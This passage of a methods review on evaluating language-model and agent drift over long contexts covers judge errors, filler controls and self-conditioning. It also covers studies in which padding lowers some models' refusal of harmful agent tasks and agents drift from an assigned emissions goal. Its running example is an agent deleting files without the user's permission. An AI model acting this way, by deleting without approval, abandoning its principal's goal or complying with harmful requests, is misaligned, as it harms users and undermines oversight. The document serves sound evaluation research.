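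On this evidence, the extra turns did not lower average adherence, while the requests for improvement lowered it by about a third of a point. But Sonnet fell from 3.05 to 2.86 in the neutral condition, with the same judge. Human raters also scored the neutral runs lower, giving averages of 3.69 for 26 single-shot runs, 3.00 for 14 neutral runs and 2.59 for 41 pressure runs. Fourteen runs are too few to establish whether the extra turns alone lower adherence. Kruthof also points out that "Continue." is not entirely neutral, because it invites the model to elaborate.

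These scores compare only final proposals. To find out when adherence fell, Kruthof had Opus score turns 1 to 5 for two of the models. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 0.45 points between turn 1 and turn 5, including 0.39 at turn 2, when the first request for novelty came. GPT-5.4 barely changed. In the neutral condition, the two models together gained 0.08 points, which could be chance. Gemini's fall looks like a content effect because it came with the first request and did not appear without requests. The test provides little evidence about long interactions, since even the longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the model's context window.

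### Restating a constraint while breaking it

After each of the first five turns, Kruthof forked the conversation and asked the model to copy out the objective, the hard constraints and the banned moves. Its answers stayed out of the main conversation, so the model never saw them again. The brief was still in the context, so this restatement probe tested whether the model could find and reproduce the constraints, not whether it remembered them.

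The models could nearly always restate the constraints. In every run where the output limit did not cut off the last probe, the answer was at least 80% accurate. Yet the proposals often departed from the same constraints. With Opus as the judge, the share of pressure runs with an accurate restatement and an adherence score below 4 ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Opus rated most of these departures as mild, giving 91.1% of them a score of 3.

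In one run with the measles brief, Flash-Lite excluded only counties with fewer than 1,000 residents, although the correct limit was 10,000. It kept the wrong figure to the end and marked the constraint as satisfied in its final checklist. On the forks after turns 2 and 4, it also gave the limit as 1,000, but on the fork after turn 5 it correctly gave 10,000.

That error was already present at turn 1, so it is not drift. Across its pressure runs, Flash-Lite scored below 4 in 42.1% of cases at turn 1, before any request for improvement, and in 86.8% at turn 5. Only the increase is evidence of a change during the conversation. An evaluator relying on the restatement probe would have missed the increase, because the restatements stayed accurate throughout.

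Leaving such questions in the transcript could make one model look more stable than it is and have no effect on another. For Qwen3-235B, the share of runs with an accurate restatement but imperfect adherence fell from 55.4% under plain pressure to 36.0% with checkpoints. For Llama, it fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. The checkpoints were prompts to reflect, so they may have influenced the models more than a simple question would.

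### Measurement errors that look like drift

GPT-5.4 scored adherence 0.535 points lower than Opus did on the same 1,057 runs. If an evaluator used Opus for early turns and GPT-5.4 for late ones, perhaps because the provider had withdrawn Opus, this gap would look like a fall in adherence larger than the effect of pressure. Using one judge throughout avoids the problem. The gap was about the same in the single-shot and pressure conditions, so each judge found a similar fall under pressure, of 0.32 or 0.34 points.

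Percentages based on a cut-off are more fragile. About 84.5% of the two judges' scores for pressure runs were either 3 or 4, and Kruthof's cut-off between full and imperfect adherence falls between those scores, so a slightly stricter judge would move many runs across it. Reporting the average score as well as the percentage makes this easier to see.

Output limits can also make a model appear to forget. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy on the last restatement probe was 81.2%, well below the other models. But the probe allowed only 1,024 tokens, and 166 of the model's 228 answers reached that limit. When Kruthof repeated these probes with a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy rose to 100%. If a model writes longer answers at greater depths, a fixed limit will cut off more of them there, and the judge will find more constraints missing.

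Sonnet's proposals had a similar problem, since 221 of its 304 runs reached a 4,096-token limit at least once. Kruthof reran Sonnet with a higher limit, which it never reached. Under pressure, its average adherence rose by 0.26 points in GPT-5.4's ratings and by 0.12 in Opus's, though the second difference could be chance. The original limit probably made Sonnet look somewhat worse than it was, but most of its departures remained in the rerun.

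The final turn introduced a different error by asking for a proposal with set sections, including "Two plausible alternatives not chosen". In the pressure runs of the two models that Kruthof scored turn by turn, the score for considering alternatives jumped by 1.42 points between turn 5 and turn 6, while adherence rose by only 0.08. The user had simply asked for alternatives, but on a plot against depth the models would seem to become more open-minded at the end. Turn 6 can fairly be compared with the single-shot condition, which used the same format, but not with turn 5. A probe should have the same wording, requested format and room for an answer at every depth.

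### Checking the judge at each depth

If a judge is shown that a reply comes from step 500, it might score the reply lower on the assumption that late replies are worse, or score it more leniently because of the work that came before. Ding and colleagues therefore showed their judge only the probe and the response. Kruthof's main judge read the whole conversation, but a second judge saw only the brief and the final proposal. Both judges measured the same 0.25-point fall in adherence, so reading the conversation did not produce the effect.

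Hiding the transcript also keeps its length from affecting the judge. In *DialFork* (2026), human annotators rated how well an assistant followed a set workflow in dialogues where it departed from the workflow at different points. In 80% of comparisons by the same annotator on the same task, the dialogue with the later departure got the higher rating. That is reasonable when rating a whole dialogue, since more of it is correct, but using such ratings to measure behaviour at one step would make late failures look milder than early ones.

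Some behaviours can't be judged from one reply. To decide whether a deletion was allowed, the judge must know whether the user gave permission 300 steps earlier. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judge models with human annotators on 200 samples from coding agents. The judges agreed well with the humans on questions such as whether the agent had damaged its environment, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), three small models (7 to 14 billion parameters) applied a policy to a log of events, and their accuracy tended to fall as the log grew from 8 to 256 events. A stronger judge may do better. Evaluators can avoid much of the difficulty by extracting the relevant facts beforehand and giving them to the judge in the same short format at every depth.

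The direction of the error is hard to predict. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on six datasets and found that accuracy fell with length on some of them but not on others. The evaluator therefore has to measure the judge's accuracy on the kind of transcript the test uses.

One way to do this is to plant known errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) damages a good agent run in specific ways, such as corrupting a value the agent passes to a tool, and checks whether the judge prefers the original. It also pads runs with useless steps to see whether the judge favours length. To test whether depth affects the judge's accuracy, an evaluator could place the same 50 violations and 50 acceptable replies in transcripts of 5, 50 and 500 steps, and compare how many of each the judge classifies correctly.

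These error rates allow the evaluator to correct the results. Let p be the true rate of violations at some depth, q the rate the judge reports, Se the share of violations it catches, and Sp the share of acceptable replies it passes. Then

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p), so p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm but catches 80% of violations at step 5 and only 40% at step 500. If the true violation rate doubles from 20% to 40% between those steps, the judge reports 16% at both, and the agent looks stable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for using a judge's miss rate to correct the reported figure, not just mentioning it as a caveat.

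Judges can miss most of the violations that humans find. Human raters found a clear violation in 30 of the 109 DriftBench runs they checked, but the judges had given only five of those 30 a score of 2 or below. On the 67 single-shot and pressure runs that the humans rated, their scores fell by 1.11 points under pressure, while the judges' fell by 0.42. One possible reason is that the judges read the models' closing checklists, which the humans did not see.

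Measures other than judge models need the same check. *Don't Ask* validated its scores again on turns 2 to 10, using conversations in which models were instructed to be at one extreme of a state or the other. The scores for the two extremes of interest were 3.2 standard deviations apart at turn 1 and 2.4 afterwards. If a measure becomes less sensitive on later turns, a stable behaviour can seem to fade.

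An evaluator doesn't need a judge model if the behaviour leaves a clear record. Ding and colleagues asked models for a single shell command with no introduction, then used a short program to check whether the reply was one line of plain text. This was a useful safeguard because the five judge models they used to score answers to the conversational probes disagreed even about the direction of the average change. For the shared drive, the evaluator needs only the agent's log, which shows whether the agent asked the user a question before issuing the deletion command.

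## Adding filler to isolate context length

An evaluator can test for a length effect by making a short history longer without adding anything relevant to the task. For the shared drive, the evaluator could copy the history at step 5, insert 50,000 tokens of unrelated text (the filler) and ask for the same cleanup. The instruction to ask first is still there, the file is just as old and the user has given no new permission, so the situation summary is the same. If the agent asks before deleting in 90% of the short copies and 70% of the padded ones, the filler caused the 20-point fall.

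The filler's length may not be the reason for a difference between the two copies, though, because every kind of filler also adds some content or an unusual format. The experiment also tests only the number of tokens, since both copies are at step 5. To test the number of turns, the evaluator can compare the same filler spread over a hundred short turns with the filler in one long message.

### What each kind of filler adds

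| Filler | What it adds besides length |
|---|---|
| Whitespace | A long blank stretch, which is rare in ordinary text |
| One sentence repeated | A pattern that the model may continue |
| Random words or tokens | Meaningless text, unlike most of the training data |
| Unrelated prose | A topic and style of its own |
| Related text | Facts the model may use, or a subject that makes the request look more or less risky |
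| Other tasks, or statements in the same format as the evidence | Rival instructions or rival answers |
| Masked tokens, which the model cannot attend to | A gap in the position numbers with nothing visible in it |

The type of filler can determine the result. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded spelling questions to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens with unrelated Korean prose, English translations, symbols or numbered lists. Some models were about as accurate with any of these fillers as with none. Others lost a lot of accuracy, especially when the filler was English and the question had 100 options. An evaluator who had tried only English filler would have attributed that loss to length.

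A little filler can also do as much harm as a lot. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) put between 1 and 300 tokens of irrelevant text before factual questions and measured how far the model's score for the correct answer fell. The drop levelled off at about 50 tokens. If 50 tokens of filler change an agent's behaviour as much as 50,000 do, the cause is the interruption and not the length of the context.

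One way to separate content from length is to compare two fillers of the same size. *Back to the Question* (2026) did this with models that read images. Adding irrelevant pictures to a question lowered accuracy, so the researchers replaced each picture with a solid black one of the same dimensions, which takes up the same number of tokens. The share of the loss due to content is then

(loss with pictures − loss with black images) / loss with pictures.

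If pictures lower performance by 10 points and black images lower it by 2.5, the pictures' content accounts for 75% of the drop. In the three models tested, content accounted for 69% to 81%. The rest is an estimate of the length effect, though black images are unusual in a prompt and may affect performance for that reason too.

### Losses despite accurate retrieval

A model in a long context might fail to find the relevant information, or find it but fail to use it. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out the first problem to measure the second. They split short problems into evidence and a question and put filler between them. The problems were school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, short programming tasks and an invented task in which the model read the values of 50 variables and added three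 of them. In separate runs, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question, and counted only exact copies as successful retrieval.

With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B copied 97% of the exam questions exactly, the same share as without filler. Its accuracy on them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

Du and colleagues summarise their result as accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models with perfect retrieval, which makes it sound more general than it is. The 85-point loss is for Llama on the variable task with essay filler, where accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. Exact copies also fell from 100% to 83% in that condition, so retrieval was not perfect. They tested retrieval only in Llama and Mistral 7B.

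Du and colleagues tested the other three models, all commercial, with only whitespace as filler. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points on the four tasks. Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points in mathematics and lost at most 3.9 on the other tasks. A Claude model fell much further, from 82.2% to 14.6% on the exam questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required form.

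The same amount of whitespace lowered the scores of Llama and Mistral by between 7 and 48 points. In one example, a model had to work out x3 from x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 blank tokens, it correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but then wrote that it could not solve the problem because it did not have the value of x2.

Du and colleagues also moved the whitespace in front of the evidence, putting the evidence right next to the question. Llama's loss on the variable task shrank from 48 to 20 points, but its loss on the exam questions hardly changed (20.2 and 19.4 points). Distance from the evidence therefore explains much of the loss on one task and almost none on the other. In an agent's history, filler separates the instruction from the current request only when it comes after the instruction. Long runs are usually arranged this way, because the instructions come at the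 start and tool results pile up after them.

Removing the long context improved accuracy, which is further evidence that the context had lowered it. Du and colleagues had Mistral copy out the evidence from mathematics problems that each contained 26,250 tokens of essay filler, then solve each problem in a new, short prompt. This raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. The same procedure added only 5.6 percentage points when there was no filler to remove, so copying the evidence cannot explain most of the improvement.

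In their last experiment, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. They left the position numbers unchanged, so the evidence and the question were still up to 30,000 positions apart. Llama and Mistral still lost between 7.9 and 50 points. Du and colleagues concluded that length does harm even without distraction.

Llama's results on the programming tasks suggest that masking does more than remove distraction. Llama lost 31.7 points with visible whitespace and 50.0 with masked filler, but the loss with masked filler should have been the smaller one if masking only removed a distraction.

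### Masked and visible filler compared

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether masking is a fair way to measure the effect of length. A replication on 1,000 exam questions confirmed the original effect. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B lost between 11 and 18 points.

Liu then compared the same filler masked and visible, which Du and colleagues had not done. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a request for the river's code. The filler was neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same neutral text masked, or competing statements that gave codes for the river and other things. The results below are for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The last column shows the probability the model gave to the correct code at 32,000 tokens, compared with a context without filler. The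 neutral filler in that column is random numbers.

| Filler | Accuracy | Probability of the correct code, relative to no filler (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, visible | 96–99% at 32,000 tokens | 99.6% |
| Neutral, masked | 48–54% at 32,000 tokens | 30% |
| Competing statements | 11–21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens | 0.9% |

(Liu reports the loss as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The medians are 0.004, 1.20 and 4.76, and the last column converts them back.)

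When the filler was random numbers, masking it lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy. The statement was equally far from the question in both cases, so distance alone cannot be the cause. Liu attributes the drop to a situation absent from training, in which position numbers jump by 30,000 with no visible tokens in between. A loss in this condition may show only that the model handles such gaps badly, and they do not arise when an agent's history simply grows.

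This undermines the masking experiment as evidence for a pure length effect, but it does not settle whether length harms reasoning. Retrieval still worked in both studies. Llama could copy the exam questions after 30,000 tokens of essays, and Liu's models could find the code. Liu's experiment does not explain the losses Du and colleagues found with essays, which came from tasks where the model had to use what it had found and the essays were visible.

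Liu tested visible filler on the exam questions only at 4,096 tokens. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with the text masked and 36.0% with whitespace. Visible neutral text therefore lowered the score only slightly at that length, but Liu did not test it on these questions at 30,000 tokens, where Du and colleagues found their largest losses. Whitespace did no harm at 2,048 tokens, so the harm grows with the amount of whitespace.

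The retrieval result is limited to one synthetic task and five models with at most 3 billion parameters, and Liu tested neutral filler beyond about 4,000 tokens mainly on one of those models. The accuracy of one model, OLMo 2 1B, fell to 91% with only 2,048 tokens of neutral filler.

### Competition for attention

The attention formula explains how thousands of neutral tokens can do less harm than one competing statement. If the evidence has attention score s and every other token j has score sⱼ, the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

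a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

When all scores are equal, the evidence's share of attention is inversely proportional to length, as in the simple case that *LaPA²* analyses. But scores enter the formula as exponents, so a token that scores well below the evidence gets almost no attention. Suppose the evidence is a single token that scores 12 points higher than each filler token. Since exp(12) is about 163,000, adding 32,000 filler tokens leaves the evidence with 163,000 / 195,000, or 84%, of the attention. With no filler, adding one other token that has the same score as the evidence reduces the evidence's share to 50%.

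Liu measured this share in the parts of each model that attended most to the evidence. Over 126,473 trials, the logarithm of the share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained between 2% and 8%. These results do not prove that lost attention caused the errors, because Liu did not manipulate attention directly. In contexts with no conflicting statement, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation.

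Almost all the increase in loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5 1.5B's average loss was 0.03 with none of these statements, 1.37 with one, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. Statements about the codes of other things made almost no difference, though Liu could check this only in short contexts, because every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one conflicting code for the river.

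Part of that loss is unrelated to attention, because a context that gives the river two codes without indicating which is right leaves the question with no single correct answer. A model that gave equal probability to the original code and n rivals would have a loss of log(n + 1), which is 0.69 for one rival and 1.10 for two. The measured losses are about twice as large, so the model did worse than chance. At 32,000 tokens, however, the contexts contained about 50 rivals on average, for which chance gives a loss of 3.9, and the measured median was 4.76. Most of the loss in the longest contexts is therefore about what any reader would have without a way to tell the codes apart.

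Filler for an agent might contain competing instructions, such as a document in which someone tells an assistant to delete old files without asking. Adding such documents would show how the agent handles conflicting instructions rather than how it handles length. Conflicting instructions still matter because long runs may collect many of them.

### Refusals in padded agent tasks

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) used filler to study safety behaviour. They started from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks (such as posting a fake video of two politicians) and benign ones, each requiring an agent to use several simulated tools. They chose the easiest version of each task, with detailed steps and a hint about which tool to call first, so that the agents would rarely fail for lack of skill.

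They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, unrelated fiction, articles on the task's subject, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
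| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the limit of its context window | Fell by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

The range for Grok reflects an inconsistency in the paper, which gives the final rate as about 10% in one place and as half of the original 80% in another.

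The refusal rates of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok moved in opposite directions, which is hard to interpret without the benign tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok refused fewer harmful tasks but could no longer complete even harmless ones. Its performance on harmful tasks had also dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Grok's behaviour therefore changed, but the lower refusal rate did not make it better at helping with harmful tasks. Shorter padding is more worrying, because Grok's refusals began to fall after about 5,000 tokens, well before its abilities collapsed.

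For GPT-4.1-nano, a rough calculation separates the effect of extra refusals from that of lost ability. At 200,000 tokens, its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of the original. If refused tasks score zero, the rise in refusals from 5% to 40% cuts the share of attempted tasks from 95% to 60%, which alone would lower the score to 63% of the original (60/95). For the score to fall to 33%, the tasks it still attempted must have scored about half as well as before (0.33 / 0.63 = 0.52). The score on benign tasks also halved, so the fall is about what the extra refusals and a general loss of ability would produce together. The calculation is approximate because AgentHarm gives partial credit to an agent that refuses midway.

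Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. A model that can't make sense of 200,000 random tokens may say that it is unable to help, and a judge may count this as a refusal. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, while its performance continued to fall.

An evaluator should therefore sort every run into one of three outcomes: the agent refused, it completed the task, or it tried and failed. Doing this for both harmful and benign tasks shows whether the agent has become more cautious about harm or has started refusing everything. Recording when each refusal happened also helps. Some agents called tools before they refused, and Grok's late refusals made up a larger share of its refusals as the context grew.

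The kind of padding also mattered. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest on harmful tasks when the padding was unrelated fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. The main results therefore come from a filler that lowered scores more than ordinary prose did. The padding made of other tasks was even less neutral. It contained harmful requests along with an instruction to ignore them, so an agent might refuse because of something in the padding.

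The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok fell more slowly when the padding came before the task. This fits the result on the variable task, where keeping the evidence next to the question reduced the decline. A test with all the padding before the task could therefore miss part of what happens in a long run.

The comparison between models is limited because GPT-5 had a different judge from the others and the models ran through different services, which may apply their own safety filters. Neither difference explains a change within one model as padding grows, unless a filter responds to length.

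### Tests on newer models

Recent models withstand neutral filler better on some tasks, but the tests are small. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models to trace chains of citations between scientific papers in contexts filled to 200,000, 500,000 or 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy stayed between 38% and 44%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%, but the change is not statistically significant. Tran and Saparov used at most 100 questions in any setting, and even with 100 at each length, the 95% interval for Gemini's change would run from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 24. The shortest context was 200,000 tokens, so any loss before that point would not appear.

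In the same study, results were similar whether the filler was computer code, essays, books, encyclopedia passages or citation records unconnected to the question. Those records had the same format as the evidence but did not contradict it, so this agrees with Liu's finding that competing text harms performance, while text that only looks similar does not.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a larger change in how models handle a user's false statements. The contexts described thousands of invented places, guilds and creatures. In one test, the user stated a wrong fact about one of them and asked whether it was right. As the context grew, models increasingly declined to answer:

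| Model | No answer at 2,000 tokens | No answer at the longest context tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 89.6% (128,000 tokens) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 78.8% (512,000 tokens) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 25.0% (512,000 tokens) |

Agreement with the false statement never exceeded 8.3% for any model, length or text format. An evaluator who measured only agreement would have called the models stable, although Haiku had almost stopped answering. Losing the ability to find facts explains only part of Haiku's drop in answers. When Eliav asked directly for a fact at 128,000 tokens, Haiku was right 82% to 87% of the time in three of the four text formats and 38% of the time in the fourth.

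The experiment does not isolate length because the filler consisted of more records like the relevant one. As a useful precaution, Eliav repeated 20 fixed questions at every length, since most questions differed from one length to the next. Gemini's recall seemed to improve from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens in one format, but it did not improve on the fixed questions. The facts for the fixed questions always came from the first 2,000 tokens, so those questions test only one placement.

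Several studies have used filler to test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) added 32,000 tokens of neutral analytical conversation and found that inappropriate agreement fell by 1.45 points on average. Conversations that revealed the user's personality changed it by between −0.36 and +10.52 points. This is good evidence against a large length effect on sycophancy at 32,000 tokens, the only length the paper tested.

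Other results suggest that some models do respond to conversation length. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found that synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout. In MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. But a synthetic conversation includes an assistant's replies, and if those are agreeable, the model may imitate them. Eliav describes an experiment by Prasad (2026) that supports this concern. Across 80,433 trials, length reliably affected sycophancy only in models with fewer than about 20 to 24 billion active parameters, and whether the filler contained agreement or correction mattered much more.

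*CyberDualEval* (2026) measures how models respond to hacking requests, in a test closer to real agent work. On 50 tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra either began each phase of an attack with a fresh context or kept its context from the earlier phases. Keeping the context lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 points and left the rate of correct compliance unchanged. A difference this small could be chance. Any real effect could come from the content of the extra context rather than its length, because that context was the model's own work on the same attack. The test had no condition with neutral text of the same length.

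### A set of control arms

For the shared drive, the evaluator could create the following versions, or arms, of one short history, all ending with the same request.

| Arm | What the evaluator adds | What a comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Nothing | The baseline |
| Small dose | 50 tokens of unrelated prose after the instruction | Whether any interruption changes behaviour |
| Neutral prose | 50,000 tokens of unrelated prose in the same place | The effect of length with ordinary text |
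| Second neutral filler | 50,000 tokens of unrelated program code in the same place | Whether the result depends on the choice of filler |
| Moved filler | The same prose before the instruction | Whether distance from the instruction matters |
| Many turns | The same prose spread over 100 turns | Whether the number of turns matters |
| Competing text | 50,000 tokens that include conflicting advice about deletions | The effect of content at equal length |

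The evaluator should also repeat the neutral arms at several lengths, because behaviour can change abruptly, as Grok's did between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. An optional masked arm can show how a model handles gaps in position, but it can't replace visible text as the measure of length.

Each arm also needs a task that tests ability without testing caution. The evaluator could ask the agent to delete a file that the user has explicitly approved for deletion. If the agent deletes the file in the short arm but does nothing in the padded arm, it has lost the ability to do the job, and a lack of unapproved deletions is weak evidence about its policy.

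Suppose the agent asks first in 90% of short copies, 89% with the small dose, 88% with either neutral filler (prose or code), and 65% with competing text. Neutral filler lowers the rate by 2 points and competing text lowers it by another 23, so content accounts for 23/25, or 92%, of the total fall. If the agent instead asks in 88% of copies with prose and 70% with code, the evaluator should report both figures, since there is no reason to treat either filler as the better measure of length alone. Even a clear result for neutral filler applies only to text that someone else wrote, while the history of a real run also contains the agent's own decisions and errors.

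## Rewriting earlier turns to isolate content

An evaluator can complement the filler test by keeping a history's length fixed and changing what its earlier turns contain. For the shared drive, the evaluator could make two versions of one 500-step history. In the first, the agent asks the user before each of twenty deletions. In the second, it deletes the same twenty files without asking, and a few neutral sentences keep the length equal. Both versions end when the agent must decide whether to ask before deleting the same outdated spreadsheet. If it asks in 90% of runs from the first version and 60% of runs from the second, length cannot explain the 30-point gap.

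The evaluator also has to check what else the edit implies. If the agent deleted twenty files without asking and the user never objected, the agent could reasonably take the silence as permission. To prevent that reading, the evaluator can add a user message after the deletions in both versions that repeats the instruction to ask first.

### A running total with planted errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) used this method on a task so simple that most of the models tested did the first step almost perfectly. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −12, the right reply is 45.

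Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models Sinha and colleagues tested, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would do so in about half of its runs (0.955¹⁵ ≈ 0.50), so the researchers also measured turn accuracy, the share of turns at which the model correctly updates its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

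Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and varied the share that were wrong. With a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, which they attribute to length. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy at turn 100 further. The number of turns was the same, so the content of the history caused this further drop. They call the effect self-conditioning because the model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own.

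The evidence for the length effect is weaker. The total starts at zero, so at turn 1 the model only has to look up a number. By turn 100 the total is typically in the hundreds (the standard deviation of one value is about 57, and 57 × √100 = 570), so the model has to find its last answer and do a harder sum. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy with a correct history. A fairer baseline would be a short history that starts from a total of several hundred. In separate tests, models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers.

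The comparison between error rates avoids this problem, since every version stops at turn 100. It is clearest in the largest models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters. They were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. These models showed a content effect and almost no length effect, at least over 100 very short turns.

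Self-conditioning can make an agent get worse over a run even if its response to any given history never changes. Suppose the chance of an error at turn t is

P(error) = 0.02 + 0.5 · eₜ,

where eₜ is the share of the agent's earlier answers that were wrong. The turn number does not appear in this rule except through the errors. Yet the average error rate rises from 2% at turn 1 to 3.9% at turn 100, and eventually levels off at 0.02 / (1 − 0.5) = 4%. As in the earlier example of confirmations and errors, the change disappears if the situation summary includes the share of earlier errors.

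Thinking models, which reason at length before each answer, did not show self-conditioning. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to continue whatever pattern its context contains. If the first explanation is right, the result may not extend to agents that have to build on their earlier work, such as coding agents working with files they wrote earlier.

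Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same benefit. The Gemma 3 models still became less accurate as errors increased, even when a program had written reasoning to match the planted answers. If an evaluator changed only the final answer, the reasoning above it would lead to a different number, and the test would measure how the model handles the contradiction.

It is unclear how often self-conditioning causes failures in real agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20% of those in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. They did not rerun those cases with the early errors removed, so an agent might instead have repeated a mistake because the task was too hard for it from the start.

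### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Menon and colleagues took their trading simulation from *Technical Report*, in which Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents return to their original goal after pursuing another one. The agent manages an investment fund. Its main goal is to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but under the system prompt it must first maximise profits until the fund reaches $5 billion. The agent then has to notice that the fund has passed this mark, sell its high-emission stocks and buy low-emission ones. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps and the emissions phase lasted 10, with each step representing a quarter of trading.

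Two scores from 0 to 1 measured goal drift in the second phase. One rises when the agent puts new money into the wrong stocks or leaves it unspent, and the other rises when the agent keeps high-emission stocks it should have sold. Drift tended to grow with the length of the first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

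A longer first phase puts more tokens in the context, adds more examples of the agent buying for profit, and leaves a more complicated portfolio to sell. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects by changing the history in three ways.

| Change | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Emptied the context after the first phase | The system prompt and the portfolio | No clear rise in drift with longer first phases |
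| Replaced the first phase with one user message that repeated a single token | The length in tokens | Much less drift, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell |
| Replaced the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results with random strings | The user's messages | Drift rose with the number of replaced steps |

The first two results make the portfolio and the token count unlikely explanations for most of the drift. However, the repeated-token control replaces many turns with one message, so it does not rule out an effect of the number of turns.

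The result with random strings is harder to interpret. The strings contain no examples of buying for profit. An agent that imitated them would write more random strings instead of calling its tools. It would then buy and sell nothing, which would give it the highest possible drift score. So the experiment shows that nonsense in the agent's own turns can stop it from acting on its goal, but not that examples of profit-seeking make an agent seek profit. A closer test would replace the profitable purchases with equally long turns in which the agent made purchases that served neither goal.

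Arike and colleagues also correlated the scores from the last two controls with the original drift scores across five lengths of the first phase. The correlations ranged from −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token and from 0.16 to 0.89 for the random strings. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and only one does. They note that most are not significant and call the evidence for imitation only suggestive. Even a high correlation would be weak evidence of imitation, because any two scores that both rise with the length of the first phase will be correlated.

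In the last test, each of two models continued from the other's history. GPT-4o mini drifted less after a first phase completed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Sonnet never put money into the wrong stocks after its own first phases, but it did after some of GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not significant either, and Sonnet still drifted far less than GPT-4o mini when both continued the same history.

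### Drift inherited from another model

Menon and colleagues extended the exchange of histories to newer models. Besides the takeover under pressure described earlier, they tested takeovers after a change of goal, this time from low emissions to profit. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second, and a newer model took over for ten more. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, only GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to zero drift, and when it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept old holdings they should have sold.

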